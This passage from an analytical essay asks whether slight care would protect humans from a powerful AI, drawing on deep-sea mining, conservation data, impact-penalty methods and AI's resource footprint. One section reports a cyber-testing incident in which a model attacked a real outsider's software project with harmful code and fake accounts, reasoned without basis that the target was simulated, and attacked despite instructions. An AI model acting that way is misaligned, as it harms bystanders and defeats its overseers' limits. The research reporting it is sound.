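| Farther untouched site | 170 | 225 |

The September figure is the same for the tracks and the sediment site because the team sampled the test area as a whole before the machine arrived. In the tracks, the number of animals fell by 37 per cent, and the average number of species per sample fell by 32 per cent, from 32.5 to 22.2. Animal numbers rose at the untouched sites, though the rises were small enough to be due to chance. If numbers in the tracks would otherwise have risen as much, the machine removed nearly half the animals there.

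The loss of species may be less serious than it sounds, because a sample with fewer animals nearly always has fewer species. Stewart and colleagues estimate that a random draw of 100 animals from the tracks would contain about 80 species, the same as before the test. The machine seems to have removed animals of all kinds more or less equally. Under the sediment cloud, the number of animals hardly changed, but a few species became more dominant, and the expected number of species in 100 animals was about 74.

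The test area had also lost almost half its animals in the two years before the machine arrived, probably because less food was sinking from the surface. This natural decline was larger than the one the machine caused. Animals can recover when the food returns, but mining removes the nodules permanently. The study left out the animals that live attached to nodules, which a mine would remove almost completely.

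It also covered only the first two months. The best evidence for longer periods is a 2017 analysis of 11 earlier tests, *Biological responses to disturbance from simulated deep-sea polymetallic nodule mining*. Tiny animals and large mobile ones often began to recover within a year, but very few groups were back to normal after two decades.

### Snails at hot springs

Hydrothermal vents, where hot, mineral-rich water comes out of the sea floor, are among the few places in the deep sea where animals do not depend mainly on sinking food. Microbes there get energy from chemicals in the water, and snails, mussels and worms live off the microbes. *Assessing the extinction risk of insular, understudied marine species* reports that only about 600 vent sites are known, most of them a third the size of a football pitch. If they were all that size, together they would cover less ground than Gunung Kanthan,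 a single limestone hill in Malaysia.

Mining companies are interested in vents because the hot water leaves deposits rich in copper, zinc and gold. In 2021 Elin Thomas and colleagues published a Red List assessment of all 184 known mollusc species that live only at vents, and classed 114 of them (62 per cent) as threatened. In the Indian Ocean, where mining companies and governments hold contracts to explore for minerals, they classed every one of these species as threatened.

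These ratings are mostly forecasts about mining and do not show that the snails are already declining. *Assessing the extinction risk of insular, understudied marine species* tested the Red List criteria on 31 vent molluscs and found that a change in the rules for an area could affect a species' rating more than better data on where it lives would. A government could therefore greatly reduce a snail's rated extinction risk through regulation alone.

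### Few extinctions and very few samples

The strongest evidence that distance protects species is how few marine species have died out. In 2015, Thomas Webb and Beth Mindel counted 19 to 24 marine extinctions among the more than 850 extinctions then on the Red List. None was a deep-sea species. The best-known victims, such as the great auk and Steller's sea cow, lived or bred on coasts where people could reach them easily.

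But Webb and Mindel also found that the difference between sea and land mostly disappeared in well-studied groups, where about 20 to 25 per cent of species were threatened in both. This suggests that the sea's record looks good partly because people have studied its species less. They have hardly studied the deep sea at all. *Carbonate compensation depth drives abyssal biogeography in the northeast Pacific* combined photographs from 12 expeditions to the Clarion–Clipperton Zone. The photographs covered just over 150,000 square metres, or about one part in 40 million of the zone, which is like surveying the wildlife of Great Britain by examining less than one football pitch.

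The lack of samples also makes alarming claims hard to support. If 30 mines each cleared 400 square kilometres a year for 20 years, they would clear 240,000 square kilometres, or 4 per cent of the zone. The species–area rule with z at 0.25 predicts that about 1 per cent of the zone's species would then disappear. The true figure could be close to zero if most species there have wide ranges, or much higher if many live in small patches, as the Malaysian snails did.

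Nobody can yet tell which is right. Stewart and colleagues identified 788 species in the mud, and nearly half of them turned up only once. A species found once might live on a single patch of sea floor or be thinly spread across the whole Pacific. The team estimated that finding nearly all the species in their study area alone would take more than 400 samples, five times as many as they had.

### Who may mine in late 2026

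No company had begun commercial nodule mining by early December 2026, but several were seeking permission. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which most countries recognise as the regulator of the seabed outside national waters, has issued 31 exploration contracts. It still has no rules for commercial mining, and delayed them again in July, as Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports. More than 40 governments oppose mining in international waters for now, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

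The United States never joined the treaty behind the ISA and is using its own law instead. The Metals Company expects the US ocean agency, NOAA, to decide by mid-December whether the company may explore and mine in international waters, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups are challenging an earlier step in that application in court. Two of the company's subsidiaries have also taken the ISA to an international tribunal. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes this as the first contested case before the tribunal's seabed chamber.

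The US government has moved faster in its own waters. On 19 November it held its first deep-sea mining lease sale, off American Samoa. Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that one company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. That is about $47 per square kilometre for an area almost the size of Greece.

Three days earlier, a federal court had ruled that the approval for the sale violated the Endangered Species Act. The judge found that the fisheries service "did not even attempt to consider potential effects of post-leasing activities" (Williams, 2026, *Federal judge rules against administration in American Samoa seabed mining lease*). On 25 November the same court ruled against the approval of a second sale, planned for the waters around Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. Mulkey (2026) describes further lawsuits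 in *How the courts could still sink Trump’s deep-sea mining plans*. In August, NOAA said it would study the environmental effects of exploration (Stevenson, 2026, *NOAA to study environmental effects of deep-sea mining*).

### How long distance lasts

Companies first discussed mining the nodules in the 1960s and had tested machines by 1979. For about sixty years, the animals living on the nodules were protected mainly by the expense of working under at least four kilometres of water and by disputes over who owned the metal. Distance only makes a resource more expensive to take, so by Soares's test the protection ends when the resource becomes valuable enough or the machines become cheap enough.

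That could happen much sooner in a faster-growing economy. If a remote resource becomes worth taking only once the economy is a hundred times larger, whatever lives there has about 156 years at 3 per cent annual growth, but less than seven if the economy doubles every year.

Physical delays do not shrink in the same way. However fast an economy grows, heat from the surface takes centuries to spread through the abyss. But air mixes around the whole planet within a year or two, so people could not count on a similar delay if machines in a distant desert released something harmful into it.

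## What small amounts of care have achieved

Once a species no longer lives far from people, its survival may depend on how much they are willing to give up for it. People ignore most species most of the time but spend a little on protecting some, so conservation is a rough test of the claim that slight care is enough.

### How much people give up

In 2023 people spent about $220 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of world output, on protecting and restoring nature, according to the UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026*. In the same year about $7.3 trillion, 33 times as much, went into activities that damage nature. A narrower estimate, in National Geographic's *A major new economic report highlights the actions that countries must take*, put conservation spending at $124 billion to $143 billion in 2019, or roughly 0.15 per cent of output. Some of this spending is self-interested,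 since a town that plants mangroves may care mostly about floods.

People also give up the use of some land and sea. In August 2026, protected and conserved areas covered 18.45 per cent of land and inland waters and 10.03 per cent of the sea, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*, which compiles the official records. Some of these areas are protected in name only. When the sea's share passed 10 per cent in April, IUCN noted that only 1.3 per cent of the ocean lay in protected areas where anyone had assessed and reported how well the management worked.

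Governments have also tended to protect places that few people wanted. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found in 2009 that protected land is mostly higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities than other land in the same country. So the 18 per cent of land that is protected accounts for much less than 18 per cent of what people could have earned from land.

Reserves can still save a lot of species. By the species–area rule with z at 0.25, if nothing at all could live outside the protected 18.45 per cent, the share of species that survived would be

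0.1845^0.25 ≈ 0.66

or about two-thirds. That is optimistic, because steep, cold land has fewer species than fertile valleys do. The number of individual animals would fall by more than four-fifths.

### Counting extinctions that did not happen

Counting the extinctions that conservation has prevented requires judging what would have happened without it. Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021) asked experts to make that judgment in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* They began with species that had fallen below 250 mature individuals at some point since 1993, and kept 39 birds and 21 mammals that still faced threats and seemed to have benefited from conservation. For each species, 28 experts on birds or 26 on mammals gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the chance that it would have died out if all conservation had stopped in 1993. The experts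 made their estimates anonymously, discussed them on conference calls and could then revise them.

Conservation prevented the extinction of 21 bird and 7 mammal species, counting only those with a middle estimate of at least 90 per cent and those that survived only in captivity. Including every species above 50 per cent raises the totals to 32 birds and 16 mammals. Ten bird and five mammal species did die out, or probably did, over the same period. Conservation therefore prevented about two-thirds to three-quarters of the extinctions that would otherwise have occurred (28 of 43 by the stricter count, 48 of 63 by the looser one).

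All the experts were co-authors of the study, and conservationists may be inclined to credit conservation. But *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* calls the result almost certainly an underestimate, because it leaves out species that conservationists helped before those species became so rare. Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues (2019) give a much larger figure in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, crediting that one law with preventing about 291 extinctions since 1973. They work for the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for the law.

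*Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026), a newer study that relies less on opinion, looked at 141 bird and mammal species whose wild populations had been below 50 at some point since 1950. "Direct action" here means dealing with whatever was killing the animals, or moving and breeding them.

| | Species | Recovered to 100 or more | Extinct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct action | 51 | 31 (61%) | 6 (12%) |
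| No direct action | 90 | 2 (2%) | 33 (37%) |

Conservationists may have picked the species that were easiest to save, so the table probably exaggerates what they could do for other species. But they mostly started work while numbers were still falling, so they were not just choosing species that were already recovering.

Of the 90 species without direct action, 29 had some other protection, such as a law or a national park. Smith and colleagues found no evidence that such measures helped a population recover without direct action as well. If that is right, it is a reason not to expect much from an agent that approves of people's survival but does nothing practical to secure it.

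### A rail, a whale and a bat

The woodhen, a flightless rail, lives only on Lord Howe Island, where the *Makambo*'s rats wiped out five other kinds of bird. By the late 1970s, hunting, pigs, cats and rodents had reduced it to about 23 individuals. Conservationists removed the pigs and cats and bred woodhens in captivity for four years, and the population then stayed at around 200 for decades. Before poisoning the rats in 2019, managers took woodhens into care so that the bait would not kill them too. With the rodents gone, the population reached 1,638 by 2024.

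Some species recover if people leave them alone. Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that humpback whales in the western South Atlantic had increased from about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000. But governments banned the hunting only after few whales were left to catch and other oils had replaced whale oil, so the whaling nations gave up much less than they would have a century earlier.

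Help came too late for the Christmas Island pipistrelle, an Australian bat weighing about three grams. Conservationists knew for more than a decade that it was in trouble. In July 2009 the government approved an attempt to catch the last bats for breeding, but by August searchers could find only one, and they failed to catch it. A few dozen tiny bats need little food or space, so money was probably not the main obstacle. Smith and colleagues blame indecision and delay. Greenblatt's worry that organisations neglect their small wishes seems to apply here.

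### Fewer extinctions, but not much less decline

Conservation often works. *The positive impact of conservation action* (2024), by Penny Langhammer and colleagues, combines 186 studies covering 665 trials that compared places or species under conservation with similar ones without it. In two-thirds of the trials, conservation improved matters or at least slowed the decline. According to ASU News' *Study* (2024), the trials span more than a century and cover species, ecosystems and genetic diversity. Some of the failures were side effects of successful conservation. For example, seahorses became scarcer in some protected waters because the protection also helped their predators.

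Conservation has had a much smaller effect on nature as a whole than on extinctions. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* reviews the Red List Index, which falls as species move towards extinction. For birds the index fell by 0.49 per cent between 1988 and 2008, and without conservation it would have fallen by at least 0.58 per cent. For mammals it fell by 0.8 per cent between 1996 and 2008 instead of 0.94. Conservation therefore reduced both declines by about 15 per cent, although the method misses species that would have got worse without help. A 2017 analysis by Anthony Waldron and colleagues, cited in a Convention on Biological Diversity document, found that conservation spending had a larger effect, reducing biodiversity loss by a median of 29 per cent per country between 1996 and 2008.

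Small budgets have prevented most of the imminent bird and mammal extinctions but only slightly slowed the decline of other wildlife populations. Keeping 200 woodhens alive takes far less than maintaining bird populations across a whole forest. These studies measure different things over different years, but the contrast is large enough to take seriously. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* likewise finds that conservation has prevented extinctions but that relatively few species have fully recovered.

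An agent that cared about humanity as much as humans care about birds might therefore make sure some people survived but do little for the other eight billion.

### Two thousandths and one billionth

Humans spend about 0.2% of their output on nature. Greenblatt thinks an AI would need to give up at most one part in a billion to avoid wrecking the Earth, and the human share is two million times that. This seems to support his side, since people are far from saintly and still give up much more than he thinks an AI would need to.

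But his billionth is a share of everything the AI will eventually have, including distant galaxies. While the AI economy is still on Earth, a billionth of what it has is almost nothing. Suppose it uses 20 terawatts, as people do today, and sets aside a billionth of that for them:

20 × 10¹² W × 10⁻⁹ = 20,000 W

A billionth of the power the world economy uses today would run about 200 human bodies. People now take 15 terawatts of plant growth. For a billionth of the economy's power to match that, the economy would have to use about 90,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

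A patient AI that was confident of gaining far more resources later could get around this by giving up a lot now, since that would barely reduce what it ends up with. Someone about to inherit a fortune can afford to be generous today for the same reason. An AI that had rivals, or that weighed what it gave up each year against only that year's resources, would have to devote far more than a billionth of its concern to people to keep most of them alive during the early stage. Human efforts to conserve other species have always been in that early stage, because people want much of the land those species live on.

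### Favourites and substitutes

Even a budget large enough in total can miss most of the species that need it. Benoit Guénard and colleagues examined about 14,600 conservation projects in 2025 and found that 83 per cent of the money went to vertebrates. About 94 per cent of threatened species got nothing, while 29 per cent of the money went to species that were not at risk. Birds and mammals are favoured, but only 51 of the 141 in *Inevitable fates?* got direct help when only a few dozen individuals remained.

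People would be more likely than most species to be an AI's favourites, because a system trained on human writing could hardly overlook humanity the way some cement companies overlook snails. But being the favourite species does not protect every member of it. Zoos, for example, keep only a few pandas.

Care can also preserve something a little different from the original. The Alagoas curassow, a large Brazilian bird, disappeared from the wild, and breeders rebuilt the population from three captive birds. They crossed some of these with a related species, so many of the birds alive today are hybrids. Bolam and colleagues count the curassow as saved, which seems reasonable for a bird. Soares worries that an AI would go much further with people and replace them with an improved imitation.

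Rescued species often still need help. The Mauritius kestrel recovered from four wild birds in 1974 to between 350 and 500 in the late 1990s, but its population had fallen below 250 by 2021. If an AI kept people alive in shelters, they would likewise depend on it continuing to care.

### Could designers add slight care on purpose?

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed one way to do it in 2019, called attainable utility preservation. It avoids having to list everything that people value. The agent instead gets a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals, which the designers can even choose at random. In a common version, the agent's reward for taking action a in situation s is

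R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the ordinary reward for the task, and n is the number of other goals. Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i from then on, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

A hypothetical machine earns 10 points for building a solar farm on a village's wheat field and 8 for building it in a desert. It has two other goals, growing wheat in the field and keeping the village pond full, at which it could score 6 and 4 if it did nothing. Building on the field would reduce these scores to 0 and 3, an average change of 3.5, while building in the desert would leave both unchanged. If the penalty weight λ is 1, the field is worth 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 points, so the machine chooses the desert. If λ is 0.1, the field is worth 9.65 points, so the machine builds there and the village loses its wheat. The machine spares the field only if λ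 is above 2/3.5, or about 0.57, so a very slight penalty would not protect the field in this case.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that the machine is penalized for gains in its ability to achieve goals as well as for losses. A machine that bought up power stations would become better at achieving almost any goal, so it would be penalized. The method therefore discourages both the resource gathering that Omohundro predicted and some of the damage it causes.

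In the first experiments, which used tiny grid worlds, the agent took a longer route instead of pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved on to SafeLife, a more complicated game in which patterns of cells grow and change. A penalty based on a single random goal was enough to make agents do their task while avoiding many side effects. That is encouraging, but SafeLife is still much simpler than an economy.

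A more basic difficulty is that the formula directly measures only what the agent can do, not what anyone else can do. If the machine could clear its panels and replant the field in a day, its own ability to grow wheat would barely change, so the villagers could starve without adding much to the penalty. The more capable the agent, the more often this will be true. Stuart Armstrong also pointed out that an agent could build a second machine to act on its behalf while its own abilities stayed much the same.

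*Be Considerate* (2022), by Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, takes a different approach, making an agent's reward depend partly on how well others in the same environment will be able to pursue their own goals afterwards. This is much closer to caring about the villagers, but the designers have to estimate what the villagers want and decide how much weight to give them. It also doesn't stop a competitor's machine, built without such a term in its reward, from taking the field.

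### Whether present AI systems weigh harm to bystanders

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In one run the model instead targeted a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted harmful code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

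The attack was a means to finishing the task, not motivated by hostility toward the maintainer. The harm was therefore not a side effect, but it is still relevant to how much weight the model gave to a bystander.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes on its earlier work, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. As they added more, the model became more likely to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

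While working, the model often argued on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the mistakes always favoured carrying on. The model may have given some weight to avoiding harm while convincing itself that nobody would be harmed, which can make an agent as dangerous as one that doesn't care.

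They then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, though Astra usually said that the results it received were fabricated. The other six models tried in 8 per cent of runs or fewer, and two of them never did. When Mythos 5 did not try, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas several other models mostly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

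Anthropic's later models attacked very rarely or never, which could mean that they give more weight to bystanders. But they also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, which could also explain the result. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did matters for Christiano's hope that training will leave AIs with some kindness. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have carried over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks, though they lacked the training details needed to check. They report that Anthropic's analysis of similar incidents at the company found the same bias towards treating targets as simulated, and related problems in other Claude models. Running mines and power stations would consist largely of long, difficult tasks. Watching an AI do such work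 gives better evidence of how it treats bystanders than asking it does, unless the AI suspects a test.

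## How large the AI economy's footprint is now

Companies, rather than AI systems, still decide where to dig mines and build power stations for AI, and those companies already use enough energy, land and material to measure. Hardly anyone counts AI separately. Most figures are for data centres, the buildings full of computers where firms train and run AI models and also handle email, video and banking.

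### Energy

The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body based in Paris. IEA (2026) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up from 416 in 2024. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives their average power:

485 × 10¹² Wh / 8,760 h ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁰ W

That is 55 gigawatts, about 7 per cent of what eight billion human bodies run on. The world used 655 exajoules of energy of all kinds in 2025, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026), which works out at 20,800 gigawatts. The data centres' share was therefore

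55 / 20,800 ≈ 0.27%

If all their electricity came from power stations that turn 40 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, the share would be nearly 0.7 per cent. Their share of the world's electricity alone is 1.7 per cent, using the total of 28,600 terawatt-hours in Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*.

AI's share has to be worked out indirectly. The agency expects data centres built mainly for AI to use about 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, out of 945 for all data centres. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of the agency's slides, shows the other data centres' electricity use growing by 40 per cent between 2025 and 2030. They would then have used about 340 terawatt-hours in 2025, which leaves a little over 140 of that year's total for the AI centres. That is an average of 16 gigawatts, or 0.08 per cent of the world's energy.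 The figure is rough because ordinary data centres also run some AI and AI centres do some other work.

| Year | Electricity used by all data centres (TWh) | Average power (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 416 | 47 |
| 2025 | 485 | 55 |
| 2030, central projection | 945 | 108 |
| 2035, lowest projection | 942 | 108 |
| 2035, central projection | 1,193 | 136 |
| 2035, highest projection | 1,637 | 187 |

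Data centres would use about 2.8 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030 under the central projection. This share is based on total world use of 33,600 terawatt-hours, the figure in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

The projection assumes a marked slowdown. AI centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, but the projected rise from about 140 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 465 in 2030 requires growth of only 27 per cent a year. If their use kept growing by 50 per cent a year, it would exceed 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than the agency expects for all data centres. The agency expects slower growth mainly because equipment is scarce. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and around five for a gas turbine, and a grid connection can take five to ten years.

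Estimates differ even for past years. The agency estimates that US data centres used 154 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, while Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated 176.

### Land, water and metals

Data centres themselves take up very little land. An AI campus at Abilene, Texas, fits about 1.2 gigawatts onto roughly 4 square kilometres. If data centres everywhere needed three times as much land per gigawatt, the world's 114 gigawatts of capacity would cover about 1,100 square kilometres, less than 0.001 per cent of ice-free land. Solar panels delivering 20 watts per square metre would need another 2,800 square kilometres to supply the 55 gigawatts, an area equal to 0.02 per cent of the world's cropland. In practice, a lot of the power comes from gas and coal, whose power stations need less land than solar panels but also depend on mines,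 wells and pipelines.

Power lines take a narrow strip of land from many people. One line planned in Maryland, partly to serve data centres in neighbouring Virginia, would be about 108 kilometres long and 46 metres wide. It would occupy only 5 square kilometres but cross hundreds of properties. In 2025 a federal judge allowed surveyors onto land whose owners had refused them entry.

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including what their power stations and chip factories use. That equals around 0.014 per cent of the roughly 4,000 trillion litres people withdraw each year from rivers, lakes and wells. Lawrence Berkeley's estimate for the United States alone is higher, at about 66 billion litres in the data centres and 800 billion for their electricity in 2023. The difference probably comes mostly from evaporation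 from hydroelectric reservoirs, which an estimate can reasonably include or leave out.

Metal use is larger but still modest. One Microsoft data centre near Chicago used about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. At that rate, the 17 gigawatts of capacity that companies added in 2025 would have taken about 460,000 tonnes, between 1 and 2 per cent of the copper the world uses in a year.

Advanced computer memory is the one thing AI uses a large share of. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes up three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Makers can supply enough for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year, and the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

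### Small world shares, large local ones

Data centres use 20 to 30 per cent of all electricity in the places where they cluster, according to the IEA, which is far above their share worldwide. Ireland's statistics office put their share of the country's metered electricity at 22 per cent in 2024. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The IEA estimates that the biggest data centre under construction could use as much electricity as two million households.

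So far, companies are mostly building AI data centres near cities, although Bardi expected machines to move to deserts, away from people. Of the 21 large AI data centres that US developers were building in mid-2026, 19 were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf. Worldwide, about 65 per cent of the capacity under construction is in existing clusters, which already have power lines, skilled workers and customers. Deserts have more sun, but that matters little to companies that take their power from the grid.

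Planned data centres would need far more electricity than existing ones use. In Texas, requests for large new grid connections, mostly for data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's present peak, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers often apply in several places for a project they mean to build once, so much of this demand will never appear. But grid planners have to decide how much to build before they know which projects will go ahead.

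The International Energy Agency warns in its latest yearly outlook, published on 19 November, that data-centre investment is pushing grids towards their limits, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese press report. But the agency expects keeping buildings cool to account for more than 40 per cent of the growth in world energy demand by 2035.

### Power prices around northern Virginia

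Northern Virginia has the densest cluster of data centres in the world. Its grid operator, PJM, serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year, and all the winning stations get the same price, set by the highest accepted bid. That price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 and $270 for the year after. In the next two auctions it reached the legal maximum, which was $329 and then $333.

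The market's independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated that data centres, including ones not yet built, accounted for about $23 billion of the $47 billion that the last three of those auctions will cost. That $23 billion is about $115 per person per year when spread over 67 million people, although businesses pay part of it directly.

An example shows how a small increase in demand can do this. Suppose a region needs 1,000 megawatts, and its existing stations will supply that for $30 a megawatt per day. A data centre needs 50 more, and the only station left charges $300. Demand has risen by 5 per cent, but every station is now paid $300, so the daily bill for the region's original customers rises from $30,000 to $300,000. Nobody has gone without power. The high price is meant to give companies a reason to build another station, but that takes years, while a data centre can be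 built in one or two.

Data centres' share of the blame for the rise in PJM's prices is in dispute. The IEA points to other causes, including delays in connecting new power stations and a rule change that gave some gas plants less credit for being available. The monitor itself complained that PJM had introduced a new auction design before testing it fully. PJM's forecasts may also count some data centres twice, and PJM has since lowered its forecast for 2026. If some of the forecast data centres are never built, customers will have paid higher prices partly because PJM overestimated demand.

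Between 2019 and 2024, US states where electricity use grew faster mostly did not have larger price increases. But state averages can hide what happens in a small area, and the first of PJM's very high prices took effect only in June 2025, after the period compared.

A new data centre can make power cheaper for residents if the grid has spare capacity, but more expensive if it doesn't. If a grid costs $600 million a year to run and sells 10 terawatt-hours, it has to charge 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 2 terawatt-hours and needs no new lines, that falls to 5 cents. If it needs new lines costing $200 million a year, the price rises to 6.7 cents.

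A Virginia legislative commission, JLARC, concluded in 2024 that data centres were then paying their full share of costs, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040. It found less reason to worry about water use and air pollution. Most of the state's data centres used no more water than a large office building, and their backup generators produced under 4 per cent of the region's nitrogen oxides.

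### Paying more before anything runs out

The same process is happening worldwide with memory chips. As AI firms bought more high-bandwidth memory, factories had less capacity to make ordinary memory, and memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A school buying laptops now competes for memory with some of the richest companies in the world, so it can still buy laptops, but fewer for the same money.

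When a good becomes scarce and its price rises, the buyers with the least money drop out, however much they need it. An extra $30 a month on the electricity bill is a nuisance to one family but leaves another with a cold house. Kulveit and colleagues expect absolute disempowerment to begin this way, with AI systems outbidding people for necessities that are still plentiful overall. Today's effects are much milder, because nobody needs to buy computer memory to stay alive and incomes have not collapsed. But they show that an industry using a quarter of 1 per cent of the world's energy can make something more expensive for nearly everyone.

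Unlike an extinction, a price increase can also be reversed. Memory makers are using the money from high prices to build new factories, which take about two years to start production. However, nobody can make more land near cities.

### Efficiency, and energy saved elsewhere

AI's energy efficiency is improving faster than that of almost any other technology. The energy used per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Google reported that a typical text question to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, one thirty-third of the amount a year earlier. Even at 1 watt-hour each, ten billion questions a day would use only about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1 per cent of the electricity data centres use.

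Total electricity use still rises because people use AI more, and for tasks that take more energy. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI centres used 50 per cent more electricity, they could have done about 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. The number of users only tripled. Much of the remaining capacity probably went to video, training and agents, which are AI systems that carry out long series of steps by themselves. The IEA estimates that an agent that reasons at length uses about 50 watt-hours per job, a thousand times as much as a short text answer from the same model. Agents can also run unattended, so human attention no longer limits how much computing people can use.

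AI could save energy in other industries too, for example by running furnaces, lorries and heating systems better. The agency estimates that existing uses could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035 if everyone adopted them. Its central projection for data centres that year comes to

1,193 TWh × 0.0036 EJ/TWh ≈ 4.3 EJ

so the possible saving is about three times as large as everything data centres would use.

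Achieving that potential saving would require better data, more digital equipment and staff who know how to use it. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that energy companies are struggling to adopt such tools. AI may also make the economy grow faster, which the agency thinks could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. The saving of 13.5 exajoules is about 3 per cent of the energy that final users consume, so the two effects could roughly cancel out.

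Even a net saving would do little for people who live near the data centres, because burning less coal at a steelworks in Brazil does not lower electricity bills in Virginia.

### Computers in orbit

Several companies want to put data centres in space, where they would need no land or water and could get sunlight nearly all the time. In November 2025, the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one powerful Nvidia AI chip, and Google announced Project Suncatcher, a design for clusters of satellites carrying its own AI chips. Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. These are mostly plans and small trials, tiny next to the 114 gigawatts on the ground.

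Launch is the largest expense for a data centre in orbit. One of SpaceX's Starlink communication satellites weighs about 20 kilograms for each kilowatt its panels produce. At $3,600 a kilogram, launching a kilowatt costs $72,000, which is more than the $40,000 to $50,000 it costs to build a kilowatt of advanced AI data centre on Earth, including chips. Google's researchers think orbital data centres could compete once launches cost about $200 a kilogram, or $4,000 for the same kilowatt, which they suggest might happen by the mid-2030s.

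Getting rid of heat is difficult as well. With no air or water to carry it away, a satellite can only radiate it, and a flat surface at 27°C radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre from each side. Radiating a gigawatt would take more than a square kilometre of radiators, and generating it would take several square kilometres of solar panels. That is possible in principle but far larger than anything people have assembled in space. Space radiation also slowly damages the chips, and broken ones are hard to replace. Each satellite adds to the risk of collisions.

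Orbital computing would therefore reduce the strain on land, water and local power grids if it becomes cheap enough. It would not ease the memory shortage, because the chips would still come from factories on Earth. Soares's point about asteroids also applies here, since a company that can build in orbit can still build in Virginia.

### What holds companies back today

The rise in memory prices is an almost pure example of the effects of indifference. No AI firm wanted laptops to become more expensive, but firms face no legal or customer pressure to buy less memory so that others can have some.

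Governments have begun to regulate data centres' demand for electricity. From January 2027, Virginia will put very large users in a separate price class, with a minimum charge and a fee for leaving early, so that other customers are less likely to pay for lines built for a data centre that closes. Ireland increasingly requires big new users to locate beside new power stations. Alberta received requests for 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, and temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 gigawatts. Several large technology companies have also signed a voluntary pledge with the US government to limit their effect on other people's bills. But governments still encourage data centres too, and at least 37 US states offer them tax breaks.

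Residents have some power to resist. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth an estimated $98 billion. This supports Jedlička's view that people will resist early, while they still can. Developers may respond by building where people object less, which is not necessarily where the harm would be smallest.

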